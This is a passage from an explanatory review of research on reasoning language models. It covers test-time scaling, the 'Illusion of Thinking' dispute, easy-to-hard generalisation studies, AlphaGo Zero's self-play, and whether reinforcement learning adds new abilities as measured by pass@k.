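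Another of their tests, more relevant to upward generalisation, used problems that a much larger model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. A model trained with penalties for wrong answers did better on these than one trained without them, and doubling the token limit widened its lead. These results are good evidence that training can teach a model to use more reasoning than it practised with. However, e3-1.7B extended its reasoning only to twice its training length, whereas recurrent networks solved parity strings 16 times as long as those they had trained on.

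### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) shows mathematically how this can depend on the training data. In its task, every answer is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the model has to work out the weights from examples. A one-layer transformer learns to estimate the weights in a single step, but at test time it takes several steps, each correcting the previous estimate.

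If the inputs vary independently and there are many examples, the error in each weight develops separately. Let $s$ be how much an input varies in the test problem, and let $\gamma$ be how much it varied in training, plus an adjustment for the limited number of examples. After $k$ steps, the error is

$$\text{error}_k = \left(1 - \frac{s}{\gamma}\right)^k \text{error}_0$$

If $s/\gamma$ is 0.5, each step halves the error, and about 3 percent of it remains after five steps. But suppose the input barely varied in training and varies a lot in the test, so that $s/\gamma$ is 3. The expression in brackets is then $-2$, so each step overshoots and doubles the size of the error. After five steps, the error is 32 times as large as it was at the start. The model learned to make large corrections for this input because the input varied so little in training, and those corrections are too large for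 the test.

Javanmard and colleagues interpret the directions in which the inputs vary as skills. In their account, longer reasoning helps if training covered the skills a problem needs and can hurt if it did not. They define a task's hardness as the total strength of its skills divided by the strength of the weakest one. A task with three skills of strength 1 has a hardness of 3. If one skill's strength drops to 0.1, the hardness rises to 21. Harder tasks take more reasoning steps to reach the same accuracy, but the steps still help if the test resembles training.

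The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on this task. It's less clear how far the theory applies to ordinary reasoning, where nobody can list the skills a problem needs or measure their strength. Javanmard and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on different kinds of mathematics problems. On test questions with long chains of reasoning, one copy scored 38 percent and the other 21 percent, compared with 27 percent for the original model. These results fit the theory, but the long chains may simply have occurred on different questions from the short ones.

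Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as an obscure person's date of birth. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning can lower performance on tasks that depend heavily on factual knowledge. It cites other work in which accuracy rises and then falls as chains of reasoning get longer, partly because errors accumulate.

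Reasoning can help if the model has learned the necessary facts but not their consequences. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about them. For example, a model that has learned that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded should be able to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. The trained model did much better on such questions than models that answered directly. It also did well on a separate set of facts left out of the reinforcement learning, so it had learned a way of reasoning that it could apply to other facts.

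The model still had trouble reversing a fact. If it had learned a description of a named person, it often could not name the person when given the description. It could guess names and recall the description that went with each, which raised its accuracy well above chance. But Chaudhry and colleagues found that it still did much worse than a model with all the facts in its input, because it too was an imperfect verifier and could not reliably check its own guesses.

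### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Puzzles that come in many sizes can test whether a reasoning model has learned a general procedure. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four such puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

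The study tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On small puzzles, ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but above a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then less as they approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

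*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the experiment had confused reasoning failures with other limits, so these results may not contradict the idea that longer reasoning lets models solve harder problems. The models had to write out every move, and at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only about 12 disks. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. Small errors can also ruin a long answer. A model that gets 99.9 percent of tokens right and can't correct its mistakes has less than a 0.005 percent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. A model could therefore understand the procedure and still show a sudden collapse in accuracy.

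Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross, but the original experiment included such cases and counted them as failures.

Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct, and each took fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran only a few trials. Writing such a program is also a standard exercise that the models had probably seen in training, so their success is weak evidence that a model can extend a procedure to a new size by reasoning. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, well before they could have run out of tokens, and suggested that they had misjudged how much they could write.

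In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which is too early for the token limit to explain. A constant error rate does not fit all of the results either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's outputs did not prevent the collapse.

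*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation about output length by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long outputs were not the only problem. On River Crossing, it easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to about 200 moves. It had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, presumably because these smaller puzzles allow far fewer solutions.

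Lawsen was therefore right about the impossible puzzles and partly right about output length. The Tower of Hanoi failures are still real evidence that these models did not reliably carry out a simple procedure at larger sizes. The River Crossing results are much weaker evidence of a limit, but they do show that a puzzle's size can be a poor measure of its difficulty.

### Less reasoning on harder problems

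*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that avoids both of Lawsen's main objections. The model receives a grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and has to say whether the rules can produce a particular string. The final answer is just yes or no, and every question has a correct answer. *RELIC* uses 200 randomly generated grammars with up to about 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

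Of eight models tested in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, getting 70 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most models did well with short strings and small grammars, but accuracy fell towards chance as the strings or grammars grew.

Standard methods for this task take a number of steps that grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs about eight times as many. The five OpenAI models instead reasoned most on strings of about 4 to 12 symbols, where they used around a tenth of the permitted tokens, and reasoned less on longer strings. Petty and colleagues could read the reasoning of three of these models. These three applied the rules up to about the same length, then increasingly guessed from superficial features, such as the length of the string. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of the other two, o3 and o4-mini, but the researchers infer from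 their similar token use that they did the same.

These models therefore used less computation on the problems that needed more, which helps explain why they did badly on large problems. But they might not have solved those problems even with longer reasoning, since a long derivation leaves many opportunities for error.

Training could be part of the reason. Setlur and colleagues found that training a model on hard problems with a short token limit made it stop too early. If the developers of these models used similar limits, different training might lead to longer reasoning on harder problems.

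## Whether training on easier problems carries over to harder ones

Correct answers to hard problems are expensive to collect, because few people can write or check them. Developers would need far fewer of them if training on easy problems carried over to hard ones. To check this, researchers train a language model on easy problems, test it on hard ones, and compare its results with those of the same model trained on hard problems or given no such training.

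### The optimistic results of 2024

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* reported that easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 2, a base model with 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions and split each into easy and hard by a human measure of difficulty:

| Questions | Easy | Hard | Share of gap recovered (percent) |
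|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | grades 3 to 5 | grade 8 | 96 ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | high school | college | 97 ± 59 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts | 72 ± 93 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79 ± 60 |

In these tests, the researchers did not change the model's parameters. They put eight or ten solved questions in its input, either all easy or all hard, and then asked it a hard question. The last column compares the benefit of the two kinds of example:

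$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

The measure compares a model's accuracy on hard questions after it has been given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. Suppose the model gets 50 percent right with no examples, 60 percent with hard ones and 59 percent with easy ones. The easy examples have recovered 90 percent of the gap, since they raise accuracy by nine points and the hard ones raise it by ten, but the model still gets 41 percent of the questions wrong.

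The margins in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, and most are wide. The general-knowledge result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a larger benefit than hard examples give. The school science result is much more precise, but ten examples raised accuracy across all the science questions only from 86 to 92 percent.

Easy examples became less useful when they were far easier than the test questions. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74 percent of the gap and third-grade examples 57 percent. But when the researchers assumed that hard examples cost twice as much to collect, spending the same budget on easy ones more often than not gave better results on hard questions. Easy data also did better when 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones were wrong.

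Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and they do not claim to have taught it new skills. The word problems fit this explanation well. Eight worked examples raised accuracy on the whole set from 5 to 56 percent, and eight examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic. The examples did more than show the format of an answer, since examples in the same format gave different results depending on their difficulty. But the researchers could not rule out contamination, so the model may have remembered some of the hard answers.

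In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues used a verifier trained on easy problems to guide a model on hard ones. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), that study found that language models fine-tuned on easy data did not necessarily do well on harder data, but models trained to score answers could. One possible reason is that each step of a long solution may be no harder to check than the steps of a short one. Finding a long solution is harder because the model has to choose the right steps in the right order.

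### A finer scale of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They ranked the questions in each of six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them, then split each ranking into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

The largest dataset was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring groups, but its results quickly got worse in the harder half. Across the datasets, training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than before training.

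Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest groups of questions got worse at easy ones. On GSM8K, training carried over moderately well in the Qwen2.5 models but hardly at all in the Llama models. On ARC, training on any group made almost no difference to performance on the others.

Some of the losses may be damage from fine-tuning rather than a failure to generalise. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with MATH, a set of competition problems, every model got worse. The researchers had to replace many of those solutions with correct ones written by language models. The models they fine-tuned had already been through instruction training, and further training could disturb how they had learned to answer.

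The groups were also small in some datasets, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K and 76 each for the smallest. The tests capped answers at 256 tokens, which may be too short for some difficult maths problems. These limits make the exact size of the decline uncertain, but the same general pattern appeared across model sizes and in both model families.

### Scores level by level

Both of those studies mostly trained models on correct answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for getting the final answer right. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a formula (level 1) to reasoning from first principles (level 5). They then trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on one level each and tested them on new problems from every level. The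 table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Training data | 3B, level 5 | 3B, all levels | 7B, level 5 | 7B, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| Level 1 | 32.5 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| Level 2 | 35.0 | 72.0 | 47.5 | 79.0 |
| Level 3 | 45.0 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| Level 4 | 47.5 | 78.5 | 55.0 | 81.0 |
| Level 5 | 47.5 | 78.5 | 52.5 | 81.5 |

Training on level 1 problems, the easiest, raised the smaller model's score on the hardest problems from 22.5 to 32.5 percent. Level 5 training raised it by 25 points. By the measure that Hase and colleagues use, level 1 training recovered 40 percent of the gain from level 5 training, and level 3 training recovered 90 percent. The paper, however, describes the 32.5 percent score as a sign that the model had learned shallow rules that collapse on harder problems.

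The larger model's results provide almost no evidence about whether training on easier problems helps with harder ones, because even training on level 5 problems raised its level 5 score by only 2.5 points. The scores on single levels are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each level had 40 test problems and that this was a net gain of one correct answer. Chen and colleagues also kept the version of each trained model that scored best on this test set, which probably exaggerates the benefit of training.

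Another of their experiments measured a larger gap, but on the level 5 problems used for training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on level 5 solved 64 percent of them, while the one trained on level 1 and the untrained model each solved 52 percent. Since level 5 training barely helped with new level 5 problems, much of that 12-point advantage probably came from having practised on the same problems.

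The results for the smaller model support the paper's broader claim that hard training problems tend to be more useful, but not the claim that easy ones fail to carry over.

### Three ways for a problem to be harder

A problem can be harder because it needs more repetitions of familiar steps, as a large maze does, familiar steps in a new arrangement, or an idea absent from the training data. School grade level and success rates don't distinguish between these, so a study that relies on them to measure difficulty can't show which kind a model has overcome.

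Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated length from arrangement using the number puzzles of the Countdown game. They trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with five or six. The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

| Numbers in the puzzle | Solved within 32 attempts, before training | Solved within 32 attempts, after training | Average success per attempt, after training |
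|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 93% | 82% |
| 5 | 2% | 68% | 36% |
| 6 | 1% | 41% | 10% |

Training on short puzzles carried over to longer ones, but the model became much less reliable as the puzzles got longer. The 7-billion-parameter version did only slightly better, solving 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 45 percent of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

To test new arrangements, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, such as 12 ÷ 4 + 5 = 8. They also removed 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it. The model still saw division and addition in other arrangements. They then gave it ten puzzles for each missing pattern and let it try each one 1,024 times.

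The untrained model used A ÷ B + C correctly in 127 of these 10,240 attempts, and the trained model in 5,631. Gains on the longer patterns varied widely. Correct uses of A ÷ B + C ÷ D rose from 24 to 7,159, but correct uses of (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D rose only from 0 to 21. The untrained model could already write most of the missing patterns but rarely used them where they were needed, so training taught it more about when to use a pattern than how to write one.

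Puzzles of the same length also differed in difficulty. For example, the models had trouble learning solutions of the form 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. A model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first division before it writes the complicated part in brackets. In four-number solutions with division as the main operation, the smallest model was right 61 percent of the time when the complicated part came last and 77 percent when it came first. When the solution split into two equal halves, the model was right 88 percent of the time.

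Park and colleagues then had a model write each operation before the numbers it applies to. This removed most of the difference between putting the complicated part first and putting it last, so some of the difficulty came from how the model had to write its answer. They conclude that structure, not length, is the main obstacle. That seems too strong, since average success fell from 82 percent on problems with four numbers to 10 percent on problems with six.

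When trained only on easy, three-number puzzles, the smallest model failed in all three runs. It never got past collecting a small reward for correct formatting without solving the puzzle. It also failed in all three runs that left out patterns in which a complicated part comes last, after subtraction or division. It succeeded in all three runs with only four-number puzzles. But the three-number runs may have failed because the puzzles were too similar rather than too easy. There are only 18 three-number patterns, compared with 96 four-number ones, and success also became more common as the researchers included more patterns chosen at random.

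Other studies test composition without controlling for length. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines three types of generalisation in mathematical reasoning (exploratory, compositional and transformative), which correspond roughly to the three kinds of difficulty here. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones, such as applying one function to the result of another. Park and colleagues object that both studies measure composition by the number of skills or the depth of their combination, which increases with length. A model that has only become better at long chains of steps could appear to have learned to combine skills in new ways.

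There is much less evidence about problems that need a new idea. Every Countdown solution uses the same four operations. The Level 5 MATH problems come closer, but the 7-billion-parameter model already solved half of them before the extra training, so its earlier training had probably covered many of the necessary ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tried stating a new rule in the problem, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The larger model's accuracy was 41 percent, compared with 75 percent on ordinary problems, and the smaller model's was 36 percent, compared with 64 percent. In the examples the paper describes, the model ignored the new rule and used the usual one. This is discouraging because following a stated rule should be easier than discovering one, but the result could reflect a strong habit more than an inability to use new ideas.

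### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare easy training with no training. If neither kind of training helps much, easy examples can provide nearly all the benefit of hard ones and still make almost no difference. That may explain the school science results, where Hase and colleagues found that easy examples were as good as hard ones and Kordi and colleagues found almost no benefit from training on any level.

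The models also started from different points. The base Llama 2 models had learned only to predict text, so a few examples could greatly improve how they answered questions. Models already trained to follow instructions presumably have less unused skill for examples to bring out. Size is a less likely explanation, because easy examples recovered a similar share of the gap in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

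The studies also used different measures of difficulty. College questions are hard for people, but a model may already know many of the answers. The hardest groups in the study by Kordi and colleagues contain the questions that language models most often get wrong, including a third-grade question about a force pushing a rolling ball. If training on easy questions mostly brings out existing skill, it should help with many college questions but do little for questions that nearly all models get wrong, which would explain both sets of results. Across the studies, training carried over less well when the gap in difficulty was large.

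Before training, the models did about as well as random guessing on Countdown puzzles. After practising on puzzles with three or four numbers, they solved many with five. This is hard to explain if training only brought out skill they already had, so it seems to have taught them a procedure that extends to longer problems. Researchers disagree, though, about whether reinforcement learning generally adds ability.

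The training method may matter too. When Park and colleagues trained the smallest model on correct solutions, it solved 33 percent of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, compared with 68 percent after reinforcement learning. But the model trained on solutions had learned to answer without working through the puzzle first, so this was not a clean comparison.

A change of topic can also look like a change in difficulty. If some BBH tasks are harder than others, the easy and hard groups will contain different tasks. Chen and colleagues found that topic alone can affect accuracy. After they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 closely related problems, its accuracy rose by about 7 points on the most similar new problems and fell by 2.5 points on the least similar ones.

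### An experiment that could settle it

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to control what a model learns before they fine-tune it. They could train two copies of a model from scratch on an invented subject, much as Abreu and colleagues did with invented facts. One copy would be trained on problems of every difficulty, and the other only on easy ones. The researchers would then fine-tune one version of each copy on easy problems and another on hard problems, with the same topics and number of examples, and leave a third version without fine-tuning.

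An experiment could fine-tune two copies of a model on easy problems, where only one copy had seen hard problems before. If fine-tuning only brings out existing skill, only that copy should improve on hard problems. If it teaches a procedure that extends to harder cases, both copies should improve. The test problems would have to become harder in one way at a time, through extra steps, a new arrangement of the same steps, or a step that neither copy had seen. Varying the gap in difficulty between the training and test problems would show how quickly the benefit fades for each kind of difficulty.

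A cheaper version could use existing models. Before training, researchers could let a model attempt each hard problem a thousand times and separate the problems it sometimes solves from those it never solves. They would have to avoid multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. If the model then trained on easy problems and improved only on the hard problems it had sometimes solved, that would suggest it already had the skill. Frequent success on problems it had never solved would be much stronger evidence that training on easy problems had taught it something new.

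## The view that reward must replace demonstration

According to the fourth view, a learner that relies on human work will stay near human level, however well it pools that work and however long it thinks. To go much further, it has to try things and learn from the results. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat one of the world's best Go players. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

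Silver and Sutton argue that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human-written text that could improve a strong model. They write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement of this. Theorems and technologies that people have not yet discovered are by definition missing from that data. Machine-written text can add to the supply, but a learner that keeps improving soon has little left to learn from text produced by a fixed method. An agent can keep learning from its own experience, because as it gets stronger it reaches situations that a weaker agent would not.

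Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on human opinion. If an expert rates a plan before anyone tries it, the agent gets no credit for a plan that is better than the expert realises. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. They imagine an agent trained on the reasoning of people a thousand years ago. It might have explained physical events in religious terms, and it would have needed to test its ideas against the world to correct them.

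Silver and Sutton claim too much when they write that agents trained in this human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", because models have already combined facts that no single demonstrator knew all of. Elsewhere in the essay, they say more cautiously that imitation alone probably can't reach superhuman level in many important subjects, and the experiments on pooling don't contradict that.

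### Searching, training and searching again

A learner without a better teacher can create one by using more computation. It searches for better answers than it would give immediately, trains itself to give those answers directly, and then searches again with its improved skill.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the clearest case, a program called AlphaGo Zero. It was given the rules of Go but no human games, and it began by playing at random. Its neural network took a position and output a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who would win. Before each move in training, the program explored 1,600 continuations, using the network to choose which ones to follow. It then used how often it had explored each move to calculate a new set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$, which usually favoured better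 moves than the network did alone.

The program played both sides of each game in this way until one side won. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and $-1$ if that player lost. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner. The second is cross-entropy, the same error measure as in Proposition 1, so the network learns its moves by imitation, with its own search as the demonstrator. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to produce directly what a slower or larger process produced.

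Copying the search perfectly would make the network only as good as the search. But a better network also guides the next search towards better moves, so the demonstrator improves from round to round. The final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. The researchers rated it against earlier versions of AlphaGo:

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
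| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which won 60 games out of 60 against top professionals in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network was nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion, so it had absorbed much of the benefit of the searches run during training. But search at test time added another 2,130 rating points. The usual rating formula implies that the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable for gaps this large. AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play therefore depended on both reward and test-time compute.

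The researchers also trained a network of the same design on the games of human experts. This network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program beat it after less than a day of training. This is strong evidence that Silver and Sutton's view holds in Go.

### What the loop needs

The loop needs a reliable verifier, such as the rules of Go, which determine who has won. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, training makes the model produce more like them, and the next round of search starts from a worse model. Errors can therefore build up from round to round, whereas in a single search they affect only one answer.

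The loop also needs some initial success. AlphaGo Zero always had it, because one side wins every game even if both play terribly. A hard mathematics problem offers no such help, as a common method for training language models, GRPO, makes clear. The model attempts each problem several times, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then scores each attempt against the others:

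$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores $-0.58$. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will, more than 99 percent of the time, fail all eight.

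Human data can provide the first successes. Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language so that software can check every step. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024, it contributed to a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Google DeepMind's announcement that year, the system also trained during the contest on variations it generated of the problems, which gave it easier places to start. AlphaProof therefore supports the case for learning from reward, but it also used human demonstrations.

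### Does reward teach language models anything new?

Reinforcement learning makes language models better at mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it teaches them to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems when both get many attempts.

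The tests covered models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models generally caught up and then passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

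In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt (percent) | Solved within 256 attempts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's score with one attempt, but the trained model could solve about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts. Most of that drop came later in training. Of the five other training methods tested, three matched the starting model at 256 attempts or beat it by a handful of problems. A short period of reinforcement learning therefore left the range of solvable problems about the same, while a longer one reduced it.

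Average scores could hide problems that only the trained model solved, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. The starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

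Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models differ from AlphaGo Zero. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model could hardly find a correct solution by starting from random text. It has to start from what it learned by predicting human text. But this training also limits what the model tries, because text very different from what it learned is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

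In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues report another result that fits this account. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH training problems and another on the test problems. Both scored 74 percent on the test, up from about 69 percent before training. If reward taught the model new solutions to particular problems, the second copy should have scored higher. With ordinary training on answers, practising on the test problems raised the score from 24 to 64 percent. However, in a separate reinforcement learning experiment on the hardest problems, the model did benefit from practising on the problems it was tested on, so the result may not hold where a model has more left to learn.

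### Problems the starting model never solved

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They argued that earlier studies had trained models too briefly, and mainly on mathematics, which the models had already practised heavily. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles, science questions and programming tasks. To stop it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which they updated periodically.

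The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. One example is Boxnet, a puzzle about planning how robot arms should move boxes to their targets. The starting model failed however many attempts the researchers gave it, but the trained model often succeeded, even though Boxnet was not among its training tasks. Another task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The model trained on networks of ten points but also improved on larger ones, so it generalised upward in the sense of solving harder problems.

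Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models with far more attempts, from 1,024 to 16,384 per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. They counted the questions that only the starting model solved and those that only the trained model solved. For the second version of ProRL, the results on 3,404 questions were:

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
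| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither model | 793 |

Some of ProRL's large gains disappeared when the models had more attempts at each question. On a hard version of the colouring task, the trained model solved 96 percent of questions with one attempt and the starting model solved 12 percent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the starting model overtook the trained one, solving 40 percent of questions within 1,024 attempts compared with the trained model's 30 percent.

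However, at the largest number of attempts tested, the first version of ProRL kept its lead on Boxnet and on networks of 20 points. Of the 48 questions that only the second version solved, 39 were outside mathematics. These results support the claim in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning can add more where a model has had less practice, though outside mathematics losses still outnumbered gains.

Wu and colleagues also found that training on worked solutions expanded a model's range more than reward did. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Before training, the model solved 63 percent of Minerva questions within 256 attempts. Afterwards, the copy trained on solutions solved 67 percent and the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 55 percent, although the reinforcement learning copy did better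 with one attempt.

Yue and colleagues got similar results with distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. For a small model, a stronger teacher may be a better source of new abilities than reward. But this doesn't explain how the strongest models improve, since they have no stronger teacher to copy. DeepSeek-R1 itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning.

### How pass@k can mislead

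A high pass@k can overstate what a model can do, because most tests check only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right number at least once in 1,024 tries, and would be almost certain to in 8,192. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model solved 93 percent of the 2024 AIME problems within 8,192 attempts, while the first version of ProRL solved 83 percent. Training had also made the ProRL model's answers much less varied. Some of the problems that only the starting model solved may therefore have been lucky guesses.

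Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the starting model solved less than 5 percent of the time. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, the model had produced at least one sound solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely.

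Pass@k can also understate what training has added. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@k tends to fall under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) even when a model learns something new. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in eight. Its chance of failing 256 times in a row is practically zero, so making it more reliable can't raise pass@256. But further training on that problem can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, so it may stop solving other problems. Only progress on problems it almost never solves can raise the score, and ordinary training gives these problems little weight.

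They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the model's average score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent with one attempt, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Training made some problems solvable that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it made a larger number unsolvable.

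When the researchers instead trained only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. There were no correct attempts to strengthen, so their method made the failed ones less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. A refined version of the method beat the starting model by three problems out of 30 on the 2025 AIME at 256 attempts, but roughly tied with it on three larger benchmarks. These results are better evidence that reinforcement learning can avoid losing abilities than that it adds many new ones.

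Chance may also explain some of the newly solved problems. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37 percent chance of failing every attempt in a test of 256 and a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next such test. So when a model is retested on problems it failed, some should look newly solvable even if the model hasn't changed. Chance affects losses in the same way, so it is unlikely to explain why Wu and colleagues found so many more losses than gains.

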